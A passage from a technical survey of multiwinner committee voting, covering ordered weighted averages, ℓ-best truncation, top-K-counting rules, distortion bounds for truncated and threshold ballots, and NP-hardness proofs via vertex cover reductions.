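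A group that can't agree on the weights could reasonably choose {a1, a2, a6}. That set scores 28 of a possible 30 points for ℓ = 1, the maximum for ℓ = 2, and 52 of a possible 53 for ℓ = 3. It therefore achieves at least 28/30, or 93 per cent, of the best possible score under any nonincreasing weights.

Such a compromise is not always available in related problems. Chakrabarty and Swamy (2018), in *Approximation Algorithms for Minimum Norm and Ordered Optimization Problems*, discuss placing k facilities to keep clients' travel distances low. The objectives range from the largest single distance to the sum of all distances. Earlier work had shown that, for any fixed approximation ratio, some inputs have no placement that achieves it for all these objectives at once.

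For large committees, checking a few values of ℓ is enough if a factor of 2 is acceptable. Doubling ℓ at most doubles an agent's score, since the added items are no better than those already counted. *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Minimum Norm Combinatorial Optimization* (Ibrahimpur and Swamy, 2020) therefore uses only powers of two. For a committee of 100, this leaves seven values, from 1 to 64.

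All these comparisons require nonincreasing weights. The identity holds for any weights, but some coefficients may be negative. The weights (0, 1, 0), which count only an agent's second-best item, have coefficients −1, 1 and 0, so a high 1-best score counts against a committee. Under these weights {a1, a2, a4}, which cannot win under any nonincreasing weights, ties for first with {a1, a2, a6} at 21 points.

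### Splitting a ranking into approval ballots

An ℓ-best score can also be split by level of utility. Suppose an agent's utilities are whole numbers, and let N(τ) be the number of chosen items that she values at τ or more. Then

T(ℓ) = Σ min(ℓ, N(τ)), summed over the levels τ = 1, 2, 3, ...

An item worth 5 points passes the first five levels and adds 1 at each. The items that pass any level τ are the agent's N(τ) best, so all of them are among her top ℓ if N(τ) ≤ ℓ, and exactly ℓ of them are otherwise. The number of her top ℓ items that pass is therefore min(ℓ, N(τ)), and summing this over all levels gives the total value of her top ℓ items.

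For example, let the utilities be 5, 4 and 1, with ℓ = 2. The numbers of items worth at least 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1. Capping each count at 2 gives 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 9, the sum of the best two utilities. Without the cap, the counts add up to 10, the sum of all three.

If utilities are not whole numbers, an integral over τ replaces the sum, and Ibrahimpur and Swamy give the formula in that form.

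With Borda utilities, each level corresponds to an approval ballot. An agent who ranks six items gives at least 5 points only to her first choice, at least 4 points to her top two, and so on, down to at least 1 point for her top five. Her ranking is therefore equivalent to five approval ballots, one approving each of these sets. The 2-best score of a committee is the sum of its scores on all agents' ballots, where each ballot contributes the number of committee members approved on it, up to two.

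| Each agent approves her | {a1, a5, a6} | {a1, a2, a6} | {a1, a2, a3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| top item | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| top 2 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| top 3 | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| top 4 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| top 5 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 45 | 49 | 44 |

The winner, {a1, a2, a6}, leads because of the ballots with two and three approvals. The ballots with five approvals add the same score to each of these committees, since each agent approves everything except her last choice and so approves at least two items in each committee.

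A single row of this table is an instance of the problem that Barman, Fawzi and colleagues (2019) call ℓ-multi-coverage in *Tight Approximation Bounds for Maximum Multi-Coverage*. The task is to choose k sets that maximize the total coverage of a universe of elements, where each element counts once for every chosen set that contains it, up to ℓ times. In a committee election, the elements are agents, and each item is the set of agents who approve it. For ℓ = 1 the aim is to give as many agents as possible at least one approved item, and without a cap the aim is to collect the most approvals. Barman and colleagues came to the problem from coding theory, where a receiver may narrow a garbled message down to a list of ℓ candidates and succeeds if the true message is on the list.

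The same splitting works for other position weights. Each level then contributes the sum of the first N(τ) weights instead of min(ℓ, N(τ)). With harmonic weights, this sum is the agent's PAV score on that level's ballot, so Harmonic Borda adds up the PAV scores across all levels. For {a1, a2, a6}, these scores are 5, 7.5, 8.5, 8.5 and 10, which again add up to 39.5.

Research on proportional representation uses the same stack of approval ballots but requires a committee to be fair on every ballot, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* (2023) studies several such requirements, including rank-PJR+. Roughly, if a group of voters is large enough to deserve j seats and all its members approve some candidate who was not elected, then they must between them approve at least j of the winners. For rank-PJR+,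 this must hold at every approval depth. Every election has a committee that satisfies rank-PJR+, but in some elections no committee satisfies the paper's stronger requirement, rank-EJR+.

*Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) considers a group that wants a single ranked list whose first r candidates can serve as a committee of size r. Such a list can't always satisfy rank-PJR+ for every r at once, but it can if the first r candidates only have to meet the requirement on the ballots where voters approve their top r.

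The Choquet integral, a more general way to combine scores, also adds up levels. It assigns a worth to every set of items, takes the set of items whose utility passes each level, and adds the worths of these sets over all levels. As *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) explains, the result is an ordered weighted average exactly when a set's worth depends only on its size. The weight of position k is then the increase in worth when a set grows from k − 1 to k items. For ℓ-best truncation, a set of s items has worth min(ℓ, s), so the first ℓ positions have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0.

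### ℓ-best scores as norms

A norm is a measure of the size of a vector, such as its ordinary length. To treat a committee score as a norm, we list an agent's utilities for all m items and replace those of the unchosen items with 0. For vectors without negative entries, a norm has three defining properties:

- It is 0 only for the vector whose entries are all 0.
- Multiplying every entry by a positive number c multiplies the norm by c.
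- The norm of x + y is at most the norm of x plus the norm of y. This is the triangle inequality.

The ℓ-best score clearly has the first two properties. The third holds because the score is the largest total that any ℓ entries can give. The ℓ-best score of x + y is the total of the entries of x and y in some ℓ positions. The entries of x in these positions add up to at most the ℓ-best score of x, and the same goes for y. The ℓ-best score of x + y is therefore at most the sum of the two scores. In optimisation this measure is known as the top-ℓ norm. It is also monotone and symmetric, like the ordered averages in the previous section.

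A sum of norms with nonnegative coefficients is again a norm if at least one coefficient is positive. By the decomposition, every ordered weighted average with nonincreasing weights is therefore a norm, unless all its weights are 0. The second-largest value is not a norm, because it is 0 for the nonzero vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). It also violates the triangle inequality, since it is 1 for their sum.

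Chakrabarty and Swamy proved that every monotone symmetric norm is the maximum of a collection of ordered averages with nonincreasing weights. So if, for every ℓ, an agent's ℓ-best score for one committee is at least as high as her score for another, she gets at least as much from the first committee under every such norm, including the Euclidean norm.

This comparison doesn't carry over to group totals, although the one for ordered averages does. Suppose two agents have utilities (2, 2) and (2, 0) for the items in one committee, and both have utilities (2, 1) for the items in another. Adding up each agent's best ℓ utilities gives both committees a total of 4 for ℓ = 1 and 6 for ℓ = 2, so they tie under any position weights. But the Euclidean lengths of the agents' utility vectors add up to about 4.83 for the first committee and 4.47 for the second.

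The norm properties explain why Latifian and colleagues' bound on distortion, for voters who sort candidates into bands and whose utilities sum to 1, holds for all values of ℓ. Their deterministic rule treats every utility as if it were at the bottom of its band, with 0 for the lowest band, and picks the best committee on that basis. This loses information in two ways:

- **Rounding within a band.** If the top of each band is δ times the bottom, the rule understates a utility above the lowest threshold by at most a factor of δ. Because the score is a monotone norm, it understates the total from these candidates by at most the same factor.
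- **Discarding the lowest band.** By the triangle inequality, the utilities in this band add at most ℓ times the lowest threshold to a voter's score. The rule sets that threshold at 1/(2m), so the loss is at most ℓ/(2m) per voter.

The best committee gives voters at least ℓ/m on average, because a random committee does so in expectation. Discarding the lowest band therefore loses at most half of the optimum for any ℓ, and the distortion is at most 2δ. With t thresholds, δ is the t-th root of 2m. For 100 candidates, the distortion bound is 400 with one threshold and about 4.3 with seven.

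The true distortion may still depend on ℓ. Latifian and colleagues also prove a lower bound for deterministic rules, and this bound shrinks as ℓ grows. With 100 candidates, three seats and one threshold, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 94 for ℓ = 1, 47 for ℓ = 2 or about 31 for ℓ = 3.

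## Truncating the weights, the scores or the ballot

"Top-k" can refer to three different ways of ignoring part of an agent's preferences. With truncated weights, only her best ℓ items among those chosen count, wherever they stand in her full ranking. With truncated scores, only the top positions of her full ranking earn points. Under ℓ-approval, for example, each of her top ℓ items gets one point and the rest get none. With truncated ballots, she ranks only her first few items, so the organiser doesn't learn how she would rank the others.

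The lone agent in the six-agent profile ranks the items a5, a4, a2, a3, a6, a1. The table shows what she contributes to the total score of the committee {a1, a2, a6} when each method keeps two items.

| Method | What counts | Her score for {a1, a2, a6} |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated weights, ℓ = 2 | her best two committee members, a2 and a6 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| 2-approval scores | committee members in her top two, a5 and a4 | 0 |
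| Two-item ballot | committee members she listed | 0 |

The two zeros have different causes. With 2-approval, the organiser may know her whole ranking but has decided that third place earns nothing. With a two-item ballot, third place might matter a great deal, but the organiser doesn't know which item is third and must assume a value for the four missing items. The table assumes 0. Using the average of the remaining Borda points instead, (3 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.5, would make her 2-best score 3, closer to the true 4.

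How long the ballots must be depends on the weights. In the six-agent profile with three places to fill, first choices alone determine the Chamberlin–Courant committee, because the agents have only three different first choices. For ℓ = 2, two-item ballots do not determine the winner. If the three agents with a shared ranking had a5 in third place, and the lone agent had a6 third and a1 and a2 last, {a1, a5, a6} would beat {a1, a2, a6} by 50 to 49. Three-item ballots are enough, because {a1, a2, a6} scores at least 49 and every other committee at most 48, however the missing positions are filled. K-Borda needs four items per ballot to establish that a3 beats a6.

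Other profiles may need longer ballots, but short ones suit rules that count only each voter's favourite committee member. Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2013), in *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation*, recommend their approximation algorithms for the Chamberlin–Courant rule particularly for truncated ballots. In their experiments on real and synthetic data, simple, fast algorithms often found near-perfect committees.

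### Counting committee members in the top K

In *Multiwinner Analogues of Plurality Rule*, Faliszewski, Slinko and colleagues (2018) study what they call top-K-counting rules, which truncate the scores at K, the committee size. An agent's score for a committee is g(x), where x is the number of committee members among her top K items and g, the counting function, is nondecreasing with g(0) = 0. Each of these rules is an OWA rule on K-approval scores, with position weights αi = g(i) − g(i − 1).

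| Rule | g(x) | Position weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc voting | x | 1, 1, ..., 1 |
| K-approval Chamberlin–Courant | 1 if x ≥ 1, otherwise 0 | 1, 0, ..., 0 |
| Perfectionist | 1 if x = K, otherwise 0 | 0, ..., 0, 1 |
| NearlyBloc | x − 1 if x ≥ 1, otherwise 0 | 0, 1, ..., 1 |

Truncating the weights as well gives g(x) = min(x, ℓ), which counts up to ℓ committee members from an agent's top K.

These rules came out of a search for the committee version of plurality, the rule that elects the candidate with the most first places. Among single-winner rules that give points for positions, only plurality always elects a candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first. Under the Borda rule, for example, if three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a, then b beats a by 7 points to 6. The fixed-majority criterion, which Debord introduced in 1993, extends this requirement to committees. If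 more than half of the voters have the same K candidates in their top K places, in any order, then those K candidates must be the only winning committee.

Suppose a fourth agent with the shared ranking joins the six-agent profile. Four of the seven agents now have a1, a2 and a3 in their top three, so the criterion requires {a1, a2, a3}. Bloc voting elects this committee with 15 points, one more than {a1, a2, a4}. The single non-transferable vote, which counts first places, fails the criterion because it elects {a1, a5, a6}. PAV on the agents' top three items also fails. It gives {a1, a2, a4} a higher score than {a1, a2, a3}, 10.5 to 10.33, because adding a3 to a1 and a2 contributes only a third of a point for each agent in the majority.

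Bloc voting passes because its counting function g is convex, which means that each additional committee member in a voter's top K adds at least as much as the one before. Let W be the majority's committee, and let a rival committee differ from it in j members. Each majority voter gives W g(K) points and the rival g(K − j), so W leads by the sum of the last j steps of g. A voter outside the majority has at most j more of the rival's members in her top K than of W's, so she can favour the rival by at most the sum of some j consecutive steps. If g is convex, that sum is no larger than the sum of the last j steps, so each majority voter at least cancels out one opponent. Since majority voters outnumber opponents, W wins as long as the last step is positive, which it is if g is convex and not constant.

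A top-K-counting rule can meet the criterion even if g is not fully convex. When there are at least 2K candidates, Faliszewski and colleagues prove that such a rule meets the criterion exactly when g is not constant and its last j steps add up to at least as much as any other j consecutive steps, for every j. The steps 1, 0, 1 satisfy this condition although the second is smaller than the first. They also prove that no other committee scoring rule, which scores committees by their members' positions in each ranking, can meet the criterion. If a rule's scores also depend on positions within the top K or below it, there is an election in which the majority outnumbers the minority by one voter but the minority's committee beats the majority's. In this election, the majority ranks any shared members first, then the rest of its own committee, then the rest of the minority's. The minority ranks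 any shared members at the bottom of its top K and the rest of the majority's committee last.

Nonincreasing position weights correspond to concave functions, whose steps never grow. Bloc voting is the only concave rule that satisfies the fixed-majority criterion, because its steps are all equal. Truncating the weights at any ℓ below K therefore violates the criterion. Whether that counts against truncation depends on the committee's purpose. Under the criterion, 51 per cent of the voters can fill every seat, which is a serious drawback in a parliament that is supposed to represent the other 49 per cent too. Nevertheless, according to *Committee Scoring Rules*, many countries use Bloc voting for local elections.

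### Which of these rules are easy to compute?

To find a Bloc winner, we only need to count how many agents have each item in their top K. A Perfectionist winner is also easy to find, because only a committee that is some agent's exact top K can score any points, which leaves at most one committee per agent to check. The Perfectionist rule is equivalent to a plurality vote in which every possible committee is a candidate. If we add one Perfectionist point to the Bloc score whenever an agent gets her entire top K, the winner is either some agent's top K or a Bloc winner, so we can still find it in polynomial time.

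Most other top-K-counting rules are harder. The K-approval Chamberlin–Courant rule is NP-hard, as is any convex rule whose steps start to change early enough, under mild conditions. NearlyBloc differs from Bloc voting only in ignoring one approved committee member per agent, yet it is hard even to approximate. To show this, we can turn a network into an election with one candidate for each node and one agent for each link. Each agent's top K consists of the two ends of her link and K − 2 candidates whom no one else supports. A committee of nodes scores one point for every link with both ends in the committee, so a high-scoring committee is a densely connected part of the network. Faliszewski and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm with any constant approximation ratio for NearlyBloc would give one for finding dense subnetworks, and researchers think it very unlikely that such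 an algorithm exists.

Concave rules are easier to approximate. A polynomial-time algorithm reaches 1 − 1/e of the best score, and for few voters another algorithm finds the exact winner. If g also stops growing after ℓ members, so that both the scores and the weights are truncated, there is an algorithm with the ratio

1 − ℓ·exp(−K²/(mℓ²)),

which approaches 1 when K² is much larger than m. This result doesn't even require g to be concave.

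Faliszewski and colleagues apply the condition to Poland's 2015 parliamentary election, with 460 seats and about 8,000 candidates. K²/m is then about 26, and the ratio is almost exactly 1 for ℓ = 1, 99.7 per cent for ℓ = 2, and only 23 per cent for ℓ = 4. The last figure is far too pessimistic, because a committee drawn at random would contain on average about 26 of each voter's 460 approved candidates, so nearly every voter would have at least four of them anyway. For the same reason, a ratio close to 1 barely distinguishes good parliaments from bad ones when every voter approves so many candidates. Voters would also need a simpler way to approve 460 people, such as approving whole blocks of candidates.

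### What short ballots cost

When agents submit truncated ballots, the organiser may elect a poor committee for lack of information. Distortion, the worst-case ratio defined earlier, measures this loss. For a randomised rule, it uses the rule's expected total utility. The results below assume that each agent's utilities sum to 1. Let r be the number of items each agent ranks.

Borodin, Halpern and colleagues, in *Distortion in Voting with Top-t Preferences*, study this question for agents who count only their favourite committee member. For deterministic rules, the answer follows from work by Caragiannis and colleagues in 2017. One item per ballot is enough for a distortion of at most

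1 + m(m − K)/K,

and no deterministic rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even with complete rankings. The single non-transferable vote achieves the bound. Its committee contains the first choices of at least a share K/m of the agents, and each agent values her first choice at 1/m or more, since it is worth at least as much to her as an average item. For 100 items and three places, the bound is about 3,234.

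To see why longer ballots don't help much, suppose there are 101 items and one place. Each of 100 items is the first choice of 1 per cent of the agents, and everyone puts the remaining item, b, second. If the rule elects b, everyone may care only about her first choice and so get nothing. If it elects another item, that item's few supporters may be indifferent between all 101 items, while everyone else splits her utility equally between her own favourite and b. Electing b would then have given about 5,000 times as much utility.

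Randomised rules do much better. For one place, the best possible distortion is proportional to the larger of √m and m/r. It falls as the ballots get longer until r reaches about √m, after which further positions bring at most a constant-factor improvement. With 10,000 films, it is therefore enough to ask for the top 100. For a committee of K items, Borodin and colleagues prove a bound of

min(2m/K, 4·max(m/r, √m)).

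With 10,000 films and three places, this bound is 4,000 for ten-item ballots and 400 for ballots of 100 items or more. When both K and r are below √m, a gap remains between this bound and the best known lower bound.

If K is at most √m, the rule flips a coin between two procedures. The first draws K items uniformly at random. The second fills in the missing parts of the rankings arbitrarily, draws a large committee of K√m items from a "stable lottery", and keeps K of its members at random. The lottery ensures that, for any given committee of K items, on average at most a share 1/√m of the agents prefer their favourite item in it to their favourite in the large committee. The arbitrary parts of the rankings can cause errors only for agents who listed none of the items in the large committee. For such an agent, either the optimal committee contains an item ranked above everything in the large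 committee, which the lottery makes rare, or the optimal committee is worth at most 1/r to her, because she values each of her r listed items at least as much as that committee.

Finding the stable lottery is slow. The approximation method that Borodin and colleagues cite takes time polynomial in m raised to the size of the large committee, which has 30 items when there are 100 items and three places. They also give a fast rule that favours items with high harmonic scores, where an item gets 1/p points for position p on a ballot and none if unlisted. Its distortion bound is worse by at most a factor that grows like the square root of log r.

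*Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) proves that, with complete rankings, a single rule can have near-optimal distortion both in this model and in one where voters' costs are their distances to the candidates. It also proves that this result does not hold when ballots list only the top few candidates.

### Asking for utility levels instead

For ballots with t utility thresholds, the deterministic rule of Latifian and colleagues has a distortion of at most 2(2m)^(1/t), as derived above. A randomised rule improves this to

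2·min(m^(1/(t+1)), m/K).

Both bounds hold for every committee size and all nonincreasing position weights, scaled so that α1 = 1.

The randomised rule chooses with equal probability between the deterministic method, with different thresholds, and a uniformly random committee. Let τ be the lowest threshold and δ the ratio between neighbouring thresholds. By the earlier argument for ℓ-best truncation, the deterministic method achieves at least 1/δ of the optimum, minus at most ℓτ/δ per agent. A random committee gives each agent at least ℓ/m on average. If δ is the (t + 1)-th root of m, then τ/δ = 1/m, so the random committee exactly makes up for this loss. The bound contains m/K because a random committee includes each item with probability K/m.

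For 100 items, the randomised rule has a bound of 20 with one threshold and about 3.6 with seven. The deterministic rule's bounds are 400 with one threshold and 4.3 with seven. The next table shows how the best possible distortion grows with m when K is fixed and each agent counts only her favourite committee member.

| Ballot | Deterministic rule | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| First choice only | m² | m |
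| Top √m items, ranked | m² | √m |
| Complete ranking | m² | √m |
| One utility threshold | m | √m |
| t utility thresholds | m^(1/t) | m^(1/(t+1)) |

One yes-or-no question about each item can thus be as useful as a complete ranking, or more so. However, the question is harder to answer than it looks. Under the randomised rule with 100 items, an agent must decide which items are each worth at least a tenth of the total value of all 100, whereas ranking films requires no such estimate.

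The threshold rules can also be hard to compute. The deterministic rule requires solving OWA-Winner exactly on the rounded utilities. This is easy with equal weights, but with one threshold and ℓ = 1 it is the approval version of the Chamberlin–Courant problem, which is NP-hard. Latifian and colleagues leave open whether polynomial-time rules can achieve comparable distortion. They can for nonincreasing position weights, because an approximate solution to the rounded problem is enough. A polynomial-time algorithm finds a committee with at least 1 − 1/e of the best rounded score, and the rest of the proof still holds, so both distortion bounds grow by a factor of at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.6. The question remains open for norms that lack diminishing returns, where this algorithm's guarantee does not apply.

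## Why unequal weights make the best committee hard to find

With equal weights, the best committee is easy to find for any utilities. As in K-Borda, it consists of the K items with the highest total utility across agents.

The best small committee is also easy to find, under any weights. There are at most m^K sets of K items, so if K is fixed, an algorithm can try them all in polynomial time. Choosing 3 films out of 100 means checking 161,700 committees. In what follows, K is part of the input and may grow with the catalogue.

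Easy problems are rare outside these two cases. Skowron and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even under (K−1)-best weights, which ignore only each agent's least-liked committee member. They call this quite surprising, since for a 100-seat committee these weights differ from equal weights only in the hundredth position.

### One ignored item is enough

To prove that a problem is NP-hard, we can show that any fast algorithm for it would also solve a problem already known to be NP-hard. Here we use the vertex cover problem. We have a network of m points, called vertices, and n links between pairs of them, called edges, and we must decide whether some set of K vertices touches every edge. Such a set is called a vertex cover.

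We turn the network into an election in which the items are the vertices and each edge has two agents. The edge agent approves only the edge's two ends, and her opposite approves every other vertex. We assume that K is at least 3 and less than m.

If a committee of K vertices contains t ends of a given edge, where t is 0, 1 or 2, then the edge agent approves t committee members and her opposite approves K − t. Under (K−1)-best weights, each agent counts at most K − 1 of the members she approves.

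- If t is 1 or 2, the limit affects neither agent, and together they contribute t + (K − t) = K points.
- If t is 0, the edge agent contributes nothing. Her opposite approves all K members but counts only K − 1, so the pair contributes K − 1 points.

Adding up the pairs gives

total score = nK − (number of edges that the committee leaves uncovered).

The best committee therefore scores nK exactly when K vertices can cover all the edges. Adding arbitrary vertices brings any smaller cover up to size K. The election has m items and 2n agents, so we can write it down in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for (K−1)-best would then also solve vertex cover in polynomial time, so (K−1)-best is NP-hard even with approval utilities.

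One example is a ring of five vertices, numbered 1 to 5, with K = 3. The table gives the combined score of the edge agent and her opposite.

| Edge | {1, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3} |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 2–3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 3–4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 4–5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| 5–1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Total | 15 | 14 |

The committee {1, 3, 4} is a vertex cover, but {1, 2, 3} misses the edge between 4 and 5. The opposite agent for that edge approves 1, 2 and 3, but only two of them count.

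With equal weights she would count the third one as well, and {1, 2, 3} would also score 15. Every pair of agents would contribute K points whatever the group chose, because exactly one agent in each pair approves any given vertex, so all committees would tie. The single zero at the end of the weight vector breaks this tie in favour of vertex covers.

Only the exact optimum is hard to find. Every committee in these elections scores at least a fraction 1 − 1/K of nK points, so a nearly optimal one is easy to find.

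### A drop in the weights near the top

The proof for (K−1)-best relies on agents who approve nearly everything. If the weights fall earlier in the vector, we can use agents who approve only a few items. Skowron and colleagues start from cubic graphs, in which every vertex has exactly three edges. Vertex cover is NP-hard even for these graphs.

This time each edge has one agent, who approves the two vertices at the edge's ends. Since each vertex has three edges, any K vertices receive 3K approvals in total, so all committees would again tie under equal weights. Under unequal weights, a committee's score also depends on how its approvals are spread over the agents.

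The corners and edges of a cube form a cubic graph with 8 vertices and 12 edges. Suppose K = 4. If we choose alternate corners, so that no two are neighbours, each of the 12 agents gets exactly one approved item. If we choose the four corners of one face, four agents get two approved items, four get one and four get none. Both committees have 12 approvals in total, but under harmonic weights the alternate corners score 12 and the face scores 4 × 1.5 + 4 × 1 = 10.

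In this example the first weight is larger than the second. If instead the first two weights are equal and the third is smaller, as in 2-best truncation, the two committees tie at 12 points, because no agent approves more than two corners. Adding one more seat and an item that everyone approves breaks the tie. The new item takes every agent's first position, so an agent's first approved corner moves to second position and her second to third. With the new item included, the alternate corners score 24 and the face scores 20.

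The same device works for any fixed position p with αp > αp+1. We add p − 1 universally approved items and p − 1 seats. Swapping one of these items in for a vertex never lowers anyone's score, so some best committee contains them all, along with K vertices. If those vertices cover every edge, the score is

n(α1 + ... + αp) + (3K − n)αp+1.

Here every agent has an approved item in position p, and 3K − n agents also have one in position p + 1. Each uncovered edge moves one approval from position p to position p + 1 and lowers the score by αp − αp+1. The committee therefore reaches the score above exactly when it contains a vertex cover. The proof assumes only that the other weights aren't negative, so it also applies to some weights that give the favourite item zero weight.

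### Every family of nonincreasing, unequal weights

The position at which the weights drop may depend on the committee size. The drop comes just before the last position under (K−1)-best weights, and in the middle under a rule that counts the better half of the committee. Skowron and colleagues combine the two constructions to cover all such cases. They prove that finding the best committee is NP-hard, even with approval utilities, for any family of weights that, for every committee size, never rise from one position to the next and are not all equal.

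The reduction builds an election with 2K seats to decide whether a cubic graph has a vertex cover of size K. Let p be the last position before the election's weights first drop.

| Position of the drop | Agents | Universally approved items | Filler items |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ≤ K | one per edge | p − 1 | K − p + 1 |
| p > K | an edge agent and her opposite for each edge | p + 1 − K | 2K − p − 1 |

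In both rows, the added items take K of the seats and leave K for vertices. The fillers serve only to use up seats, and no agent attached to an edge approves them. The construction gives each filler enough new supporters of its own to guarantee it a seat. The paper's figure of 2K − p + 1 fillers for an early drop is a slip, because together with the p − 1 universal items they would take all 2K seats and leave none for vertices.

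With an early drop, the score works as in the cube example. With a late drop, an opposite agent who approves all K chosen vertices has p + 1 approved items on the committee, including the universal ones. The last of these gets the weight just after the drop, so the pair of agents for her edge loses α_p − α_{p+1}. If the committee contains either end of the edge, neither agent has more than p approved items, and the pair loses nothing.

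The theorem applies to Proportional Approval Voting, to ℓ-best truncation whether ℓ is fixed or grows with K, and to arithmetic and geometric weights. The size of the drop doesn't matter. Even a last weight of 0.999 after a row of ones makes the problem NP-hard, because the competing committees in these elections have the same remaining terms, so any difference decides the winner.

### Borda utilities

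These proofs don't transfer directly to rankings. An agent who approves two vertices can be indifferent among the rest, but Borda utilities give every item a different value.

For ℓ-best truncation with a fixed ℓ, hardness follows easily from the case ℓ = 1, which is the Chamberlin–Courant rule. Procaccia, Rosenschein and Zohar (2008) showed that this rule is NP-hard for approval utilities, and Lu and Boutilier (2011) showed the same for Borda utilities. To extend these results to a larger ℓ, we put the same ℓ − 1 new items at the top of every ranking and add ℓ − 1 seats. The new items take up all but one of the positions that count, so each agent counts only her favourite among the other committee members. Her Borda points for the old items stay the same, because nothing new ranks below them.

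In the six-agent profile, for instance, putting a new item b first in every ranking gives it 6 points from each agent. With four seats and ℓ = 2, the best committee is b together with the old Chamberlin–Courant winners a1, a5 and a6. This committee scores 36 + 30 = 66 points.

The proof for (K−1)-best takes more work. Skowron and colleagues imitate approval ballots by inserting a long block of filler items into each ranking. One agent in each pair ranks the ends of her edge above the block and the other vertices below it, and her partner does the reverse. A vertex above the block is then worth far more than one below it. The fillers themselves now get many points, so the proof adds many agents who rank them last. These agents come in pairs with the vertices in opposite orders. Two further items, which every best committee contains, occupy the position that each of these agents ignores. Each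 added pair therefore gives the same score to every choice of K vertices. For the five-vertex ring with K = 3, the construction needs 980 fillers and about 4.9 million pairs of extra agents. Both numbers are polynomial in the size of the network, which is enough for the proof.

The results table in Skowron and colleagues' paper leaves the exact complexity open for arithmetic, geometric and Hurwicz weights on Borda utilities. It omits harmonic weights, which later papers address. *Multiwinner Rules on Paths From k-Borda to Chamberlin–Courant* (2017) states that the problem is NP-hard for the weights 1, 1/2^q, 1/3^q and so on, for every q > 0. Bredereck and colleagues also list Harmonic Borda as NP-hard. Both papers attribute the result to Skowron and colleagues, but neither gives a proof for rankings, and Skowron and colleagues' general theorem covers only approval utilities.

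A short construction fills this gap and settles the three open entries. It uses a cubic graph with one agent per edge and L private items for each agent. Each agent ranks the two ends of her edge first, then her private items, then the other vertices, and finally the other agents' private items, of which there are B = (n − 1)L. Each end of her edge is worth at least B + L to her, and the other vertices are worth between B and B + m. Her private items may be worth almost as much to her as the ends, but to every other agent they are worth less than any vertex.

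If K vertices cover all the edges, their total score is at least

nB(α1 + ... + αK) + L(nα1 + (3K − n)α2).

Now suppose that the weights are nonincreasing and that the committee contains neither an end of some agent's edge nor any of her private items. Then at most n − 1 agents have a highly valued item in first position. The committee loses at least L(α1 − α2) compared with the score above, and small differences between utilities can make up at most nm(α1 + ... + αK) of this loss. If L exceeds nm(α1 + ... + αK)/(α1 − α2), any committee that reaches the score above must therefore contain an end of each agent's edge or one of her private items. Replacing each private item with an end of its owner's edge produces a vertex cover of at most K vertices.

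For harmonic, arithmetic and geometric weights, the required L is polynomial in the size of the network, so the problem is NP-hard on Borda utilities for all three. For the cube with K = 4 and harmonic weights, 401 private items per agent are enough. The problem is also NP-hard on Borda utilities with Hurwicz weights for any λ above 0, but the proof needs one more step because these weights rise again in the last position. That last weight adds much to an agent's utility only if the committee consists entirely of her private items and the ends of her edge. Such a committee contains a highly valued item for at most five agents, so in a large network it scores lower than a vertex cover.

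These results don't rule out finding the best committee in a typical election. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) reports that a commercial solver took between less than two seconds and five hours to find Harmonic Borda winners in artificial elections with 100 candidates and 100 voters. When voters ranked the candidates completely at random, the average was about two and a half minutes. Elections generated from one model of left–right politics took less than four seconds. The slowest elections were close to the pattern in which every candidate appears equally often in every position. In that pattern all candidates have the same Borda total, as the vertices do in the approval constructions, so the totals don't help identify the best committee.

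### Are equal weights the only easy case?

If the ballots are restricted enough, the best committee can be easy to find even with unequal weights. Under the single non-transferable vote, for example, each agent gives a point to only one item, so the weights after the first never matter. Among rules based on rankings, *Committee Scoring Rules* describes the easy exceptions as those that score each candidate separately, along with the Perfectionist rule.

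Faliszewski and colleagues warn that the hardness results for general OWA rules don't carry over directly when agents give points only to their top K items, and (K−1)-best weights show why. An agent who approves exactly K items fully approves only one committee, her top K, so ignoring the last item lowers the scores of at most n committees. An algorithm can list the n + 1 committees with the most approvals in polynomial time. At least one of these loses nothing, and no committee outside the list can beat it, so the list contains a winner. In the vertex cover proof, an opposite agent approves m − 2 items, so she may fully approve too many committees to list this way.

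For unrestricted utilities, Skowron and colleagues conjecture that equal weights are the only natural family for which an algorithm can find the best committee in polynomial time. They need the word "natural" because their theorem requires the weights to be unequal at every committee size, so it doesn't cover an artificial family that alternates between equal weights for a long range of sizes and (1, 0, ..., 0) for another.

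In a footnote, they point out that if P ≠ NP, such a family can be neither in P nor NP-complete. Deciding whether some committee reaches a given score then has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it is not among the hardest problems in NP either. The argument follows a 1975 theorem by Richard Ladner. Each range of Chamberlin–Courant weights continues until the next algorithm on a list of all polynomial-time algorithms has given a wrong answer. Each range of equal weights continues until the next candidate reduction from an NP-complete problem has failed, which must eventually happen because elections with equal weights are easy to solve. As a result, no algorithm on the list is correct for the whole family, and no reduction works for all of it.

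## Approximation when better-liked items count more

Finding the best committee under unequal nonincreasing weights is NP-hard, but it is easy to find one with at least 63 per cent of the best possible score by adding items one at a time, always choosing the item that raises the score the most. A slower method guarantees a higher percentage for most weights, and with Borda utilities a polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best score.

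### Greedy selection

A score is submodular if an item never adds more to the score of a larger committee than to that of a smaller one inside it. Each agent's ℓ-best score is submodular because the utility a new item must exceed to count never falls as the committee grows. Nonnegative combinations of submodular scores are also submodular. The score under any nonincreasing weights is such a combination of ℓ-best scores, so it is submodular for all utilities.

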